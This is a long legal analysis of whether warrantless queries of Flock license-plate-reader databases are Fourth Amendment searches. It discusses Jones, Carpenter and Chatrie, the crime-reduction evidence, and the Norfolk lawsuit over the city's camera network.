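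The white paper names one contrary ruling, *Commonwealth v. Bell*, by a Virginia trial judge in 2024, whose reasoning Virginia's Court of Appeals has since rejected in another case. On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court for the Northern District of Oklahoma held in *United States v. Kyle* that an officer had needed a warrant to look up a month of a car's readings. *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026) reports that Hill acknowledged that "nearly every court" to consider the technology had ruled the other way. One of the rulings on Flock's list comes from the same court. Most of the federal decisions on the list are by trial judges, whose rulings do not bind even their own colleagues.

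Commentators have since described the trend in opposite ways. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) said that courts have ruled "almost uniformly" for the police and noted that a California judge threw out a challenge to San Jose's cameras the day after *Kyle*. That suit relied on the state constitution. A month later, the law professor Tokson wrote in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. An Ohio court then sided with the police, according to Frank's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera* (2026). So did Lewis in Alabama, who found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive.

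Most of the rulings favor Flock, but the handful issued since *Chatrie* are split. MacLean and Zwillinger reported in October that appeals were pending in the Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits. Those decisions will matter more than the other rulings because they will bind the trial courts in their circuits.

### What the cameras do for policing

Police departments clearly want plate readers. Every department serving more than a million people used them, as did nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with at least 500 deputies, according to federal survey figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers*. It is much harder to say how much crime the readers solve or prevent.

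Most of the impressive figures come from Flock. The company credits its cameras with aiding a million investigations, but that count does not show how many of the cases police would have solved anyway. In 2024 it published a study by its own employees, overseen by two academics, which concluded that police use Flock to solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics later told the news site 404 Media that he had concerns about the study. The 10% figure is hard to believe because American police solve somewhat under a fifth of the serious violent and property crimes reported to them. Unless the study counted crimes very differently, police would have to be using Flock in more than half of the crimes they solve.

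Flock's individual cases are more persuasive, at least as evidence that the cameras sometimes help. Police in Rantoul, Illinois, installed a dozen readers in June 2021. After a shooting on July 4 injured five people, police made arrests promptly and later used Flock data to identify a second suspect in 14 minutes, according to Flock Safety. In Taylorville, also in Illinois, police entered a missing older person's vehicle into the system, and readings from neighboring towns helped officers reunite the person with their family. But Flock chose these examples itself and would not choose queries that led nowhere.

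Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. In a trial published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly chose which of 30 high-crime areas in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions would get patrols with plate readers. They found no measurable reduction in crime. The trial tested a few readers on police cars, mostly for finding stolen vehicles, so it is weak evidence about a dense network of fixed cameras with a month of stored readings.

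The results on car theft are more favorable. Tokson notes that defenders cite research suggesting that the cameras can reduce it. Flock promotes what it calls an independent study under the headline that vehicle thefts fell 11% after its cameras went live. Judging the cameras' effect requires a comparison with similar places that lacked them, and vehicle thefts fell about 17% nationwide in 2024 alone.

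In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Wheeler (2026) calls the overall evidence that plate readers reduce crime "pretty meh." He is a criminologist who works mostly with police departments, though he was an expert witness for the drivers who sued Norfolk. He still thinks the cameras are a good investment because they are cheap. He puts the price well under $3,000 per camera and supposes that helping to solve a case is worth at least $500, so a camera would cover its cost with about six extra solved cases. Wheeler admits that this is "hand-wavy," but it is a more sensible case for the cameras than Flock's 10%, and it doesn't require them to have much effect on the crime rate.

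### Why usefulness does not decide whether there was a search

Whether an act is a search depends on what it intrudes on, not on how useful it is. The FBI's recording of Charles Katz's calls was a search even though it caught him placing bets. An officer who reads the plates in a parking lot for an hour and learns nothing has not searched anyone. Evidence of Flock's success, whether strong or weak, therefore cannot show whether a historical query is a search under the Fourth Amendment.

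How much a search helps the police becomes relevant once a court has decided that a search occurred and must judge whether it was reasonable. In *Class*, the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the vehicle identification number, so reading it through the windshield would not have been a search, however little it helped the police. Reaching into the car was a search, but the Court allowed it without a warrant after weighing highway safety and the officers' safety against a brief intrusion. It also mattered that the officers had seen Class break traffic laws.

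The Supreme Court limited that kind of weighing in *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978). Detectives had searched an apartment for four days without a warrant after a man shot and killed an undercover officer there. The Court accepted that the public has a strong interest in solving murders, but refused to exempt murder scenes from the warrant requirement. The emergency exception may still cover the hunt for a gunman or a missing person.

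If queries are searches, the relevant evidence is how much a warrant requirement would hinder police. None of the figures above measure that, and most do not separate alerts from historical queries. Wheeler expects that requiring warrants for historical searches would not seriously impede investigations, but experts quoted by Smalley (2026) in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* think it would make the system significantly less valuable to police. Flock supports state rules for its cameras but "draws the line at warrants," according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026).

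## How the Supreme Court came to protect location records

Flock's broad argument is that nothing a driver does on a public road is private from the police. It rests on *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case. If the Supreme Court still read *Knotts* that way, the senators would have no constitutional case, however many cameras Flock put up. But the Court has since moved away from that reading. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held that police conducted a search when they used newer technology to learn where a suspect had been. Only *Jones* involved tracking a car, and none of the three involved a plate reader.

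### The GPS tracker in *Jones*

In 2005, the FBI and the Washington, D.C., police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They got a warrant to install a GPS tracker on a Jeep registered to his wife within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. Agents attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so the government had to defend the tracking as if it had no warrant. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position to within about 100 feet. It produced more than 2,000 pages of data, which helped link Jones to a house full of drugs and cash.

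The trial judge followed *Knotts* and admitted all the data except the readings from the garage at Jones's home. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the conviction, in a ruling that made the aggregation argument prominent. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but that there was practically no chance one stranger would see a whole month of them. He concluded that Jones had never exposed the whole month of trips to the public, and that together they showed habits that no single trip did. Judge Sentelle's remark about adding up zeros was a reply to this ruling.

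In January 2012, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had searched Jones, but they split over which act was the search, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *United States v. Jones*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, said it was attaching the tracker, because the agents had trespassed on private property to get information. Welty notes in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking* that Scalia treated trespass as a second way to prove a search, alongside the *Katz* test, and so did not decide whether tracking alone would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court also didn't decide whether the search was reasonable, because the government had not raised the point in the lower court, according to the opinion's text in Constitutional Law Reporter (2012).

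Scalia's ruling does not help drivers who object to plate readers, because a camera on a pole does not touch their cars. The separate opinions help them more.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three colleagues, based his opinion on the month of monitoring rather than the trespass. Before computers, he wrote, the main protection for privacy was practical. Following one car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. People therefore reasonably expected that police would not do it to them. Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He did not say where the limit was, but he wrote that the police had passed it before the end of the fourth week.

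Scalia replied that this left hard questions, such as how to treat two days of tracking a man suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Alito had no precise answer and thought legislatures might be better placed than courts to provide one.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking. She wrote that even short-term tracking could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer, and that the government could store such records cheaply and search them for years. She also questioned the rule that people lose privacy protection for whatever they disclose to a company, calling it "ill suited to the digital age," as the Huffington Post's *Warrantless GPS Tracking Unconstitutional, Supreme Court Rules* (2012) reported.

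Alito, the three justices who joined him, and Sotomayor all thought that tracking a car on public roads for a month was a search even without a trespass. Their opinions did not bind lower courts, but in them the five justices answered a question that Flock treats as settled in its broad argument. Noffsinger, in *The New McCarthyism*, attributes the growing support for the aggregation argument partly to these opinions, and argues that the highest court in Massachusetts got the theory wrong when it applied it to plate readers in *McCarthy*. The tracker followed Jones's Jeep everywhere, while a driver can go a long way between two Flock cameras.

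### Phone records in *Carpenter*

The views of those five justices became law six years later, in a case about phones. Police had arrested several men for robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores around Detroit, and one of them confessed and named accomplices. Prosecutors then asked two phone companies for cell-site location information on one accomplice, Timothy Carpenter. These records show which cell towers a phone connected to, and so roughly where it was. Prosecutors used a court order under the Stored Communications Act rather than a warrant. The Act required only "reasonable grounds" for believing that the records were relevant, according to the ruling's text on FindLaw. One company handed over 127 days of records, which placed Carpenter's phone near several of the robberies when they happened.

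The Court ruled for Carpenter by five votes to four. Relying on the separate opinions in *Jones*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements," including movements in public. He considered phone records more intrusive than a tracker on a car because people get out of their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police who use a tracker must also choose their suspect first, while phone companies keep records on everyone, so police can pick a person later and look back through years of movements at almost no cost.

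Most of this also describes historical queries on Flock. But plate readers can't track people indoors, and the completeness of their record of a car's movements depends on the number of cameras.

The holding was narrower than the reasoning. Roberts wrote that the Court needed to decide only that getting seven days of records was a search, and he left open whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

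The government had relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to someone else. The doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the checks and deposit slips his bank kept. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same about the numbers a man dialed on his home telephone. The Court reasoned that both men, by giving the information to a company, had taken the risk that it would tell the police.

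Roberts refused to extend the third-party doctrine to cell-site records because they reveal far more than a list of dialed numbers and because phone users do not really share them. A phone creates these records whenever it is on, and hardly anyone can manage without a phone. He left *Miller* and *Smith* in place for the kinds of records they covered.

The third-party doctrine doesn't fit plate readers well, because a driver who passes a Flock camera has not opened an account with Flock or handed it anything. Flock's better argument is the one from *Knotts*, that the driver shows the plate to everyone on the street. Even so, a judge who accepts Roberts's point that carrying a phone is not much of a choice could reasonably think the same of driving. State law requires drivers to display a plate, and in much of the country it is hard to hold a job without a car.

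*Carpenter* also contains the sentence about cameras that Flock relies on. The Court described its decision as narrow and said it did not address conventional surveillance tools "such as security cameras," in the words of the summary in Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Court was only listing questions it had not considered, so lower courts should not read *Carpenter* as a ruling against cameras or as a ruling that every camera system is lawful.

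It is also unclear whether Flock's network is "conventional." Chad Marlow of the ACLU told the senators that police had used plate readers for about twenty years by 2018, so the device was not new. But a security camera over a shop door does not let an officer in another state type in a plate and see where the car has been. Flock's argument is stronger for a few cameras in one town than for the shared network.

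### Hawley's summary of *Carpenter*

The letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published cites pages 309–10 of *Carpenter* for the claim that a full record of someone's past movements is "different in kind" from ordinary observation in public. This is a fair summary of the opinion. On page 309 Roberts calls phone location records "encyclopedic," and on page 310 he contrasts following a suspect for a short time, which police have always done, with recording all of a person's movements. But the page reference is too narrow, because the discussion of looking back in time is on pages 311 and 312. The closest phrase to "different in kind" is "qualitatively different," on page 309, but Roberts used it to compare phone location records with bank records and dialed numbers, and Hawley has merged that comparison with the one about watching someone in public.

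Page 310 also has a sentence that would have suited Hawley better, because it is about driving. Roberts, quoting Alito's opinion in *Jones*, wrote that people did not expect police to "secretly monitor and catalogue every single movement of an individual's car." A lawyer for Flock would stress the words "every single movement," because no plate-reader network records all of a car's movements.

### The robbery and the geofence in *Chatrie*

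On the afternoon of May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He gave a teller a note demanding $100,000, pulled out a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. More than three weeks later, police still did not know who he was.

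On June 14, they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the devices that were in a given area during a given time. The warrant was for Google's data and covered a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union. Google had the data because its Location History feature, when turned on, logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that more than 500 million people had turned the feature on.

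The warrant set out three steps. Google first gave police data, without names, for 19 users who had been inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. Officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements inside and outside the circle. Officers then picked three and got their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential neighborhood right after it.

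Chatrie asked the court to exclude the evidence. The trial judge thought the warrant was invalid but admitted the data because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, decided that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared the data with Google and it covered only two hours. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on that question.

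The Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search. Kagan wrote for herself, Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled it invalid because it let officers choose whose movements to get at the second step, and whose names at the third, without going back to a judge. Even if the Fourth Circuit agrees that the warrant was invalid, Chatrie could still lose if it again finds that the officers acted in good faith.

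*Chatrie* matters for plate readers because of what it counted as a search. The police in that case had asked a judge first, but an officer who runs a historical query on Flock normally has not.

### Why two hours was enough

Most of Kagan's opinion applies *Carpenter* to a more precise kind of record. Cell towers logged Carpenter's position about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of up to four square miles. Location History makes about 720 entries a day. Kagan added that users treat it as a personal journal they can consult and edit, and that this makes it more their own than a phone company's tower records.

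Kagan again rejected the third-party doctrine. The government argued that nobody had forced Chatrie to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that Google kept prompting users to turn it on and warned many of them that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but didn't explain how closely it would track them. She also thought the government's approach made little sense for phones in general, since nearly everything people do on one involves agreeing to some feature.

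The government's main argument was that two hours is too short a time to reveal much about anyone. Kagan gave several answers, and they matter a great deal for plate readers:

- A short record can be very revealing. Like Sotomayor in *Jones*, she mentioned a trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and added that police could use two hours of data to see who attended a gun show or a political rally.
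- The Fourth Amendment does not start to apply only when police have taken a lot. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees just a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI recorded only 18 minutes of Charles Katz's calls.
- Police who choose two hours from a complete database have not limited their power much, because they can choose whichever two hours they like after the event.
- A time limit would be hard to apply. If police could have six hours of data without a warrant, Kagan asked, could they get one batch in the morning and another in the afternoon?

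The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search cannot depend on what officers find, since they do not know that in advance. Officers running a historical query do not know what it will show either.

She then wrote that the Court had limited *Knotts* to a rudimentary beeper and had already declined to extend it to GPS trackers and cell-site records. She added that the surveillance in *Knotts* had been "confined to public roads," while a phone goes indoors with its owner. Goldsticker relies on this contrast in defending Flock.

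### Gorsuch and the dissenters

Gorsuch would drop the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text and leaves judges to guess what people expect. He asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two should violate his privacy when an officer could tail him for just as long. He preferred to ask whether the government had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects." He concluded that Location History was Chatrie's property, because Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it, and because many states treat computer data as property. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data after handing it to Google for safekeeping, just as a driver still owns a car after giving the keys to a valet.

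This reasoning does little for drivers, because a plate reading belongs to whoever runs the camera. The driver cannot edit or delete it and usually does not know it exists. Gorsuch's vote in *Chatrie* is therefore poor evidence of how he would vote on Flock. If he sided with the police, drivers would need the votes of Kagan and all four justices who joined her opinion, or a dissenter's vote to replace one they lost.

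Alito wrote the main dissent. He argued that the Court should not have taken the case, partly because Chatrie was almost certain to lose anyway and partly because Google had changed its system in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. Clarence Thomas joined only that part of the dissent. On the merits, Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine. He wrote that Chatrie had chosen to use Location History and that police had obtained just two hours of data centered on a public place, whereas *Carpenter* had involved a record of everything a man did for months.

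Amy Coney Barrett joined much of Alito's argument on the merits and added one paragraph. She had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*, but thought the Fourth Amendment did not protect information about Chatrie's "public movements" that he had chosen to give Google. Her use of the word "public" suggests that drivers would have difficulty winning her vote, although they do not volunteer their data as she thought Chatrie had.

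Alito is harder to predict. He argued in *Jones* that long-term tracking of a car on public roads was a search, and he quoted that opinion in his *Chatrie* dissent as still correct. His reasoning might lead him to side with a driver if a network recorded the driver often enough for a month, but it would not if the query covered only an afternoon.

### Two readings for plate cameras

None of the opinions in *Chatrie* mentions plate readers or license plates. They mention cameras only in describing the robbery, where footage helped show how the robber had arrived. The justices neither repeated nor withdrew what *Carpenter* had said about security cameras. Both sides therefore have to argue from the Court's reasoning, which they have interpreted in opposite ways.

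Under the broad reading, *Chatrie* settled that the amount of location data does not matter. If obtaining two hours of data is a search, police cannot defend a historical query by saying that it returned only a few readings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Chatrie, took the ruling to mean that "even short-term surveillance" of people's movements is a search, in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026). The Institute for Justice, the law firm behind the Norfolk lawsuit, wrote in *The Future for License Plate Readers* (2026) that the decision "may upend" mass surveillance by plate readers. Brown and Canon argued in *The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance* (2026) that Kentucky's new law on plate cameras already seemed to conflict with the Constitution.

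Police can also use Flock much as they used Google in *Chatrie*. An officer can ask for every vehicle that drove through an area at a given time, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). This resembles a geofence search, but it needs no warrant and can return plate numbers at once, whereas Google withheld names until the last step.

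Flock reads *Chatrie* narrowly: the decision protects phone records because phones follow people indoors, and it does not cover sightings of cars on roads. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* points out that *Chatrie* "was not an ALPR case," and that Google's data included movements inside homes and other private places. Kagan's summary of the holding also refers only to cell-phone location information.

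Both readings are incomplete when put this simply. Kagan wrote that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of quantity, so a court must first decide whether it applies to plate readings. In *Chatrie* it applied because police could access nearly all of a phone user's movements, in public and in private, and the two hours were a selection from that. Drivers would have to prove that Flock's database is similarly complete, at least for travel by car, which the broad reading assumes.

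The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with *Jones*. Kagan repeated that five justices in that case had considered GPS tracking of a vehicle a search, and that *Carpenter* had agreed "even though the movements occurred in public." If only indoor movements counted, those justices would have had no reason to object to tracking a Jeep along public roads. Kagan also first distinguished *Knotts* because its beeper was primitive, and then gave public roads as an additional reason. Her opinion gives Flock a good argument that roads are different, but it doesn't establish that records of a car's movements on them can never be private.

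It is unclear how Flock's data compares with the location data in *Chatrie*. At one entry every two minutes, two hours of Location History contains about 60 positions. Flock's cameras scan the average vehicle around 70 times a month, if the company's figures are right, so a month of plate readings can contain about as many positions, each of which places the car precisely. But the 60 positions formed a continuous path, while the 70 readings may all come from the same two intersections on the way to work.

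The more defensible view, then, is that location records on public roads can be private if the system that makes them is complete enough. Oddly, if a court took this view and also followed Kagan on duration, even a one-hour query would be a search once the network was dense enough, while a month-long query before then might not be. Alito's approach in *Jones*, which looks at how much police actually learned about one person, would avoid that sudden change, but it has the line-drawing problems Kagan wanted to escape.

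### The reaction since June

Alito warned that the ruling would "send seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law. As he described it, the majority's test was only whether police can easily get location information with technology that did not exist in an earlier age. Plate readers would clearly meet that test. But dissenters often describe a ruling as broader than it is, and the majority did not adopt his description.

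Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* called his prediction "overblown" and the decision "primarily a modest and incremental expansion" of *Carpenter*, which mainly removed the time limit. That seems a better account of the decision, though removing the time limit is the part that matters most for short queries. Some legal scholars and opponents of plate readers expect a wider effect, and say in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* that the ruling could extend to the cameras.

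The Court did not overrule *Miller* in *Chatrie*, so police still do not need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment for ordinary bank records. A few commentators have applied *Chatrie* too broadly. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* applied the ruling's principle to plate readers, ride-share records and financial transactions alike, and said that police need a particular reason to search a particular person.

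Trial judges have disagreed too. In September 2026, Judge Virginia Phillips of the federal court for the Central District of California held that querying Flock's database is not a search, Reason reported. In October, Judge Hill reached the opposite conclusion in *Kyle*, the Oklahoma case.

That case began in May, when a Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, saw a Mazda with a California plate on a highway. He followed it and looked up the plate on Flock, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he knew only where the plate came from. The readings showed that the car had gone west from Oklahoma to somewhere near the California-Arizona border and then returned. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, ostensibly for changing lanes without signaling, and searched her car. Hill excluded the Flock evidence and whatever Alaniz found in the car, according to Bot Mutiny's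 *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026).

Hill wrote that freedom from "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance while in public" is a reasonable expectation. She explained that people would not be surprised if a friend mentioned seeing them drive past a store last week, but they would not expect a stranger to produce a 30-day log of their car's movements with photographs. This aggregation argument draws more on the separate opinions in *Jones* than on Kagan's point that two hours is enough. A judge who found it persuasive could still let police look up a car's movements for a single afternoon without a warrant. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the decision, according to Constantin's *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (2026).

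## Whether a city's cameras record enough to count as tracking

If a sufficiently complete record of a car's movements on public roads can be private, courts need to know how complete a camera system's records are. Few cases have examined that as closely as *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, in which two drivers challenged all of the Virginia city's Flock cameras. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city because the cameras recorded too little of the drivers' movements. The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had apparently not ruled by early December.

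### The drivers and the cameras

The Institute for Justice filed the suit in October 2024 for Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker from neighboring Portsmouth who often drives into Norfolk to visit family or take clients to appointments. They object to the city recording everyone's driving without a warrant and want a court to declare the practice unconstitutional and stop it. Nobody suspected either of them of a crime, and the case does not involve an officer looking up their plates.

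Norfolk police planned to rent 20 cameras in 2022. By January 2023 they had signed a five-year agreement for 172, and they later added a few more. Tampa Free Press' *Eyes in the Sky* gives the current total as 176, while *Opening Brief of Appellants*, by the drivers' lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), gives it as 175. The cameras stand in 75 clusters, so they cover fewer than half as many places as there are cameras.

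A police captain chose the sites using maps of violent crime and calls for service. He also covered the roads into and out of the city and tried to place the cameras so that suspects couldn't avoid them. The police chief told the city council in 2023 that drivers could hardly go "any distance without running into a camera." Over 29 days in spring 2025, the system counted about 41 million passing vehicles, or around 8,100 per camera per day. Flock's figures imply a national average of 5,500.

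Norfolk kept readings for 30 days until July 2025, when a new state law cut the limit to 21 days. According to Soyfer and Frommer, the city does not apply that limit to readings officers have downloaded.

WHRO (2026), the local public broadcaster, reported that the city's cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times in about four and a half months. The appeal brief gives the same count for Schmidt, from February 19 to July 2, 2025, and one fewer for Arrington, 324, from February 19 to July 3. These totals cover only the city's own cameras, but Flock cameras across the region, including Norfolk's, recorded Schmidt at least 526 times and Arrington at least 849 times.

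### Why the same judge ruled both ways

The city first asked Chief Judge Mark Davis to dismiss the case, and he refused on February 5, 2025. A judge at that stage has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, and Davis decided that those facts plausibly described a search, according to Wagh's summary, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2025). *Judge Rules Lawsuit Challenging Norfolk’s Use of Flock Cameras Can Proceed* (2025), an announcement by the drivers' law firm, the Institute for Justice, quotes his remark that a "reasonable person" could believe the system was violating their rights. The drivers still had to prove their allegations.

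Flock then asked to join the case as a party, and Davis denied the request in May 2025. Eight days later, one of Flock's lawyers applied to appear for the city, according to the docket published with Wagh's summary.

Both sides asked Davis to decide the case without a trial. He noted in his *Opinion and Order* (2026) that two friend-of-the-court briefs and a statement from the federal government supported the city. On January 27, 2026, he ruled for Norfolk.

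Davis accepted that the recording affected the drivers enough to give them standing to sue. Following *Carpenter*, he also accepted that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements. But he held that surveillance intrudes on that expectation only when police are "cataloging the whole, or nearly the whole," of those movements. Norfolk's cameras photograph cars at scattered points and leave long gaps, so he considered their use lawful. He described the readings as one part of a "larger investigative jigsaw puzzle" that police have to complete with other evidence.

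The judge also warned that a larger system could record enough to count as tracking. He wrote that Fourth Amendment analysis "must remain nimble" because police technology is changing so fast, Courthouse News reported. The judgment therefore covers Norfolk's cameras roughly as they stood in 2025 and gives little support to Flock's broad argument.

Davis ruled differently the second time largely because the evidence had changed. In 2025 he had only the drivers' description of a system that followed them everywhere, but by 2026 he had months of their plate readings, which were sparse.

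### Readings per day

The rates below are the totals divided by the number of days. The last two rows show the phone records from the Supreme Court's cases.

| Record | Location points per day | What each point shows |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's car, Norfolk's cameras | 3.5 | The car at a particular camera |
| Arrington's car, Norfolk's cameras | 2.4 | The car at a particular camera |
| Schmidt's car, all Flock cameras in the region | 3.9 | The car at a particular camera |
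| Arrington's car, all Flock cameras in the region | 6.3 | The car at a particular camera |
| Phone in *Carpenter* | 101 | The phone within an area of up to four square miles |
| Phone in *Chatrie*, one point every two minutes | 720 | The phone to within about 20 meters |

These numbers strongly favor the city. Carpenter's phone produced almost 30 times as many points per day as Norfolk's cameras recorded for Schmidt, and Chatrie's produced about 200 times as many. Even Arrington's regional rate is about a sixteenth of Carpenter's. The city's main expert, labor economist Valentin Estevez, calculated slightly lower rates of 3.2 and 2.1 per day because he removed repeat readings that the same camera made within a minute.

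Soyfer and Frommer say this compares unlike things, because people drive for only about an hour a day. Carpenter's 101 points a day average 4.2 per hour. If Schmidt drove for an hour a day, the cameras recorded him at a similar rate, about 3.5 times per hour of driving.

The adjustment is fair up to a point, since a plate reader cannot record a parked car across town. But the lawyers are comparing the car's one busy hour with the phone's average hour. Carpenter's phone kept producing points during the other 23 hours, including while he was inside buildings, and Chatrie's phone logged about 30 points in any hour. The cameras may record a drive about as well as old cell-tower records did, but they record much less of the rest of the day.

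The drivers' case is stronger on precision, because a plate reading puts a car at a known spot, heading in a known direction, while a cell-tower record could mean that Carpenter was in any of thousands of buildings. The difference is smaller in Norfolk than the table suggests, because Verizon's tower areas there average about 0.4 square miles, according to an estimate in the drivers' brief.

A daily rate also hides how the readings accumulate. Over the 21-day retention period, Schmidt's rate produces about 74 readings and Arrington's about 50.

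### What police can work out from the gaps

Estevez found that the average gap between readings within a day was about 47.5 minutes and 3.5 miles for Schmidt, and 49.5 minutes and 2.5 miles for Arrington. Davis relied on such gaps in finding that the cameras did not track the drivers. But driving 3.5 miles in a city takes only about ten minutes, so Schmidt was probably parked for half an hour or more during a typical gap.

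Soyfer and Frommer argue that such averages exaggerate how much driving the cameras miss. They describe a commuter who passes two cameras 15 minutes apart on the way to work and two more, also 15 minutes apart, on the way home. The car sits at work for eight and a half hours in between. The average gap between readings is three hours, although the cameras have recorded both ends of each stretch of driving. An officer with those four readings would have a good idea of the commuter's day.

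One of their two experts on what an officer could infer, the applied mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, used regional transport data to generate more than 15,000 realistic trips within Norfolk. About 79% of them passed at least one camera. He counted 55% as reconstructible, meaning that an officer could infer the route between the first camera and the last. For a driver with six regular trips, he put the chance that at least one was reconstructible at 99.4%, and the chance that at least three were at 77.9%.

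These results show that the cameras cover much of the city's traffic, but the results have two weaknesses as evidence of tracking. First, an officer can reconstruct a trip only up to the last camera, and the private part often comes after that. Second, the high percentages for six trips are roughly what one would get by treating each trip as an independent 55% chance. But most of a person's trips start from the same home, so a driver in a neighborhood with many cameras may have nearly every trip recorded, while one who lives near few cameras may have almost none recorded.

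Andrew Wheeler, the criminologist who thinks plate readers are a good investment, analyzed the drivers' actual plate readings. He said he could tell when and how often Schmidt went to his local supermarket. On a day when cameras recorded Arrington 14 times, she was photographed heading into her father's neighborhood and, about an hour later, heading out. Wheeler inferred that she had visited her father, and for how long.

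Estevez called these inferences speculative, and Wheeler agreed that they were not certain. An officer who did not know where Arrington's father lived would learn only that she had spent an hour somewhere in the area. But police can look up relatives' addresses, and the Court in *Carpenter* applied the Fourth Amendment even though officers had to combine phone records with other information. The inference about Arrington seems at least as good as many that police drew from cell-tower records.

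The bigger problem is that 14 readings in a day is far from normal for her. The example shows what the cameras can sometimes reveal, but Estevez's averages are a better guide to what they usually record. Soyfer and Frommer say the legal test is what a technology can reveal, and accuse Davis of ignoring that. He did consider it, and found that they had not shown the system was "capable of tracking the whole" of someone's movements, as Courthouse News quoted him. Davis and the drivers' lawyers disagree about what the cameras must be capable of. He required a nearly complete record, and they think it is enough if police can work out a person's habits.

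### Baltimore's planes and the Cape Cod bridges

The lawyers take their test from *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, which the full Fourth Circuit decided 8–7 in 2021. In 2020, Baltimore police had hired a company to fly planes over the city in daylight. The planes' cameras photographed about 90% of the city every second, and the company kept the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as dots, so police had to use street cameras and plate readers to identify them.

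The court rejected the city's argument that this could not be tracking because the planes lost sight of people at night and whenever they went indoors. It distinguished brief tracking from "prolonged tracking that can reveal intimate details through habits and patterns," and put the planes in the second category. It reasoned that police could often find the same person again the next morning because many people start and end their days at home. The judges compared the program to fitting everyone in the city with an ankle monitor.

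*Beautiful Struggle* is the strongest precedent the Norfolk drivers have. It binds any three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, and under it, using a surveillance system can be a search even if the system's coverage has large gaps. Davis's phrase "nearly the whole" is hard to reconcile with that ruling, which went against aerial surveillance that recorded nobody after dark.

Norfolk's cameras identify a car at once by its plate and link its readings from one day to the next. With images from Baltimore's planes, an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of one person's movements, according to the dissent. But the planes could follow a car without a break for its whole trip, and at one image per second, an hour outdoors produced up to 3,600 positions. Norfolk's cameras cannot record anything close to that, which is the city's best argument that the Baltimore ruling does not cover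 them.

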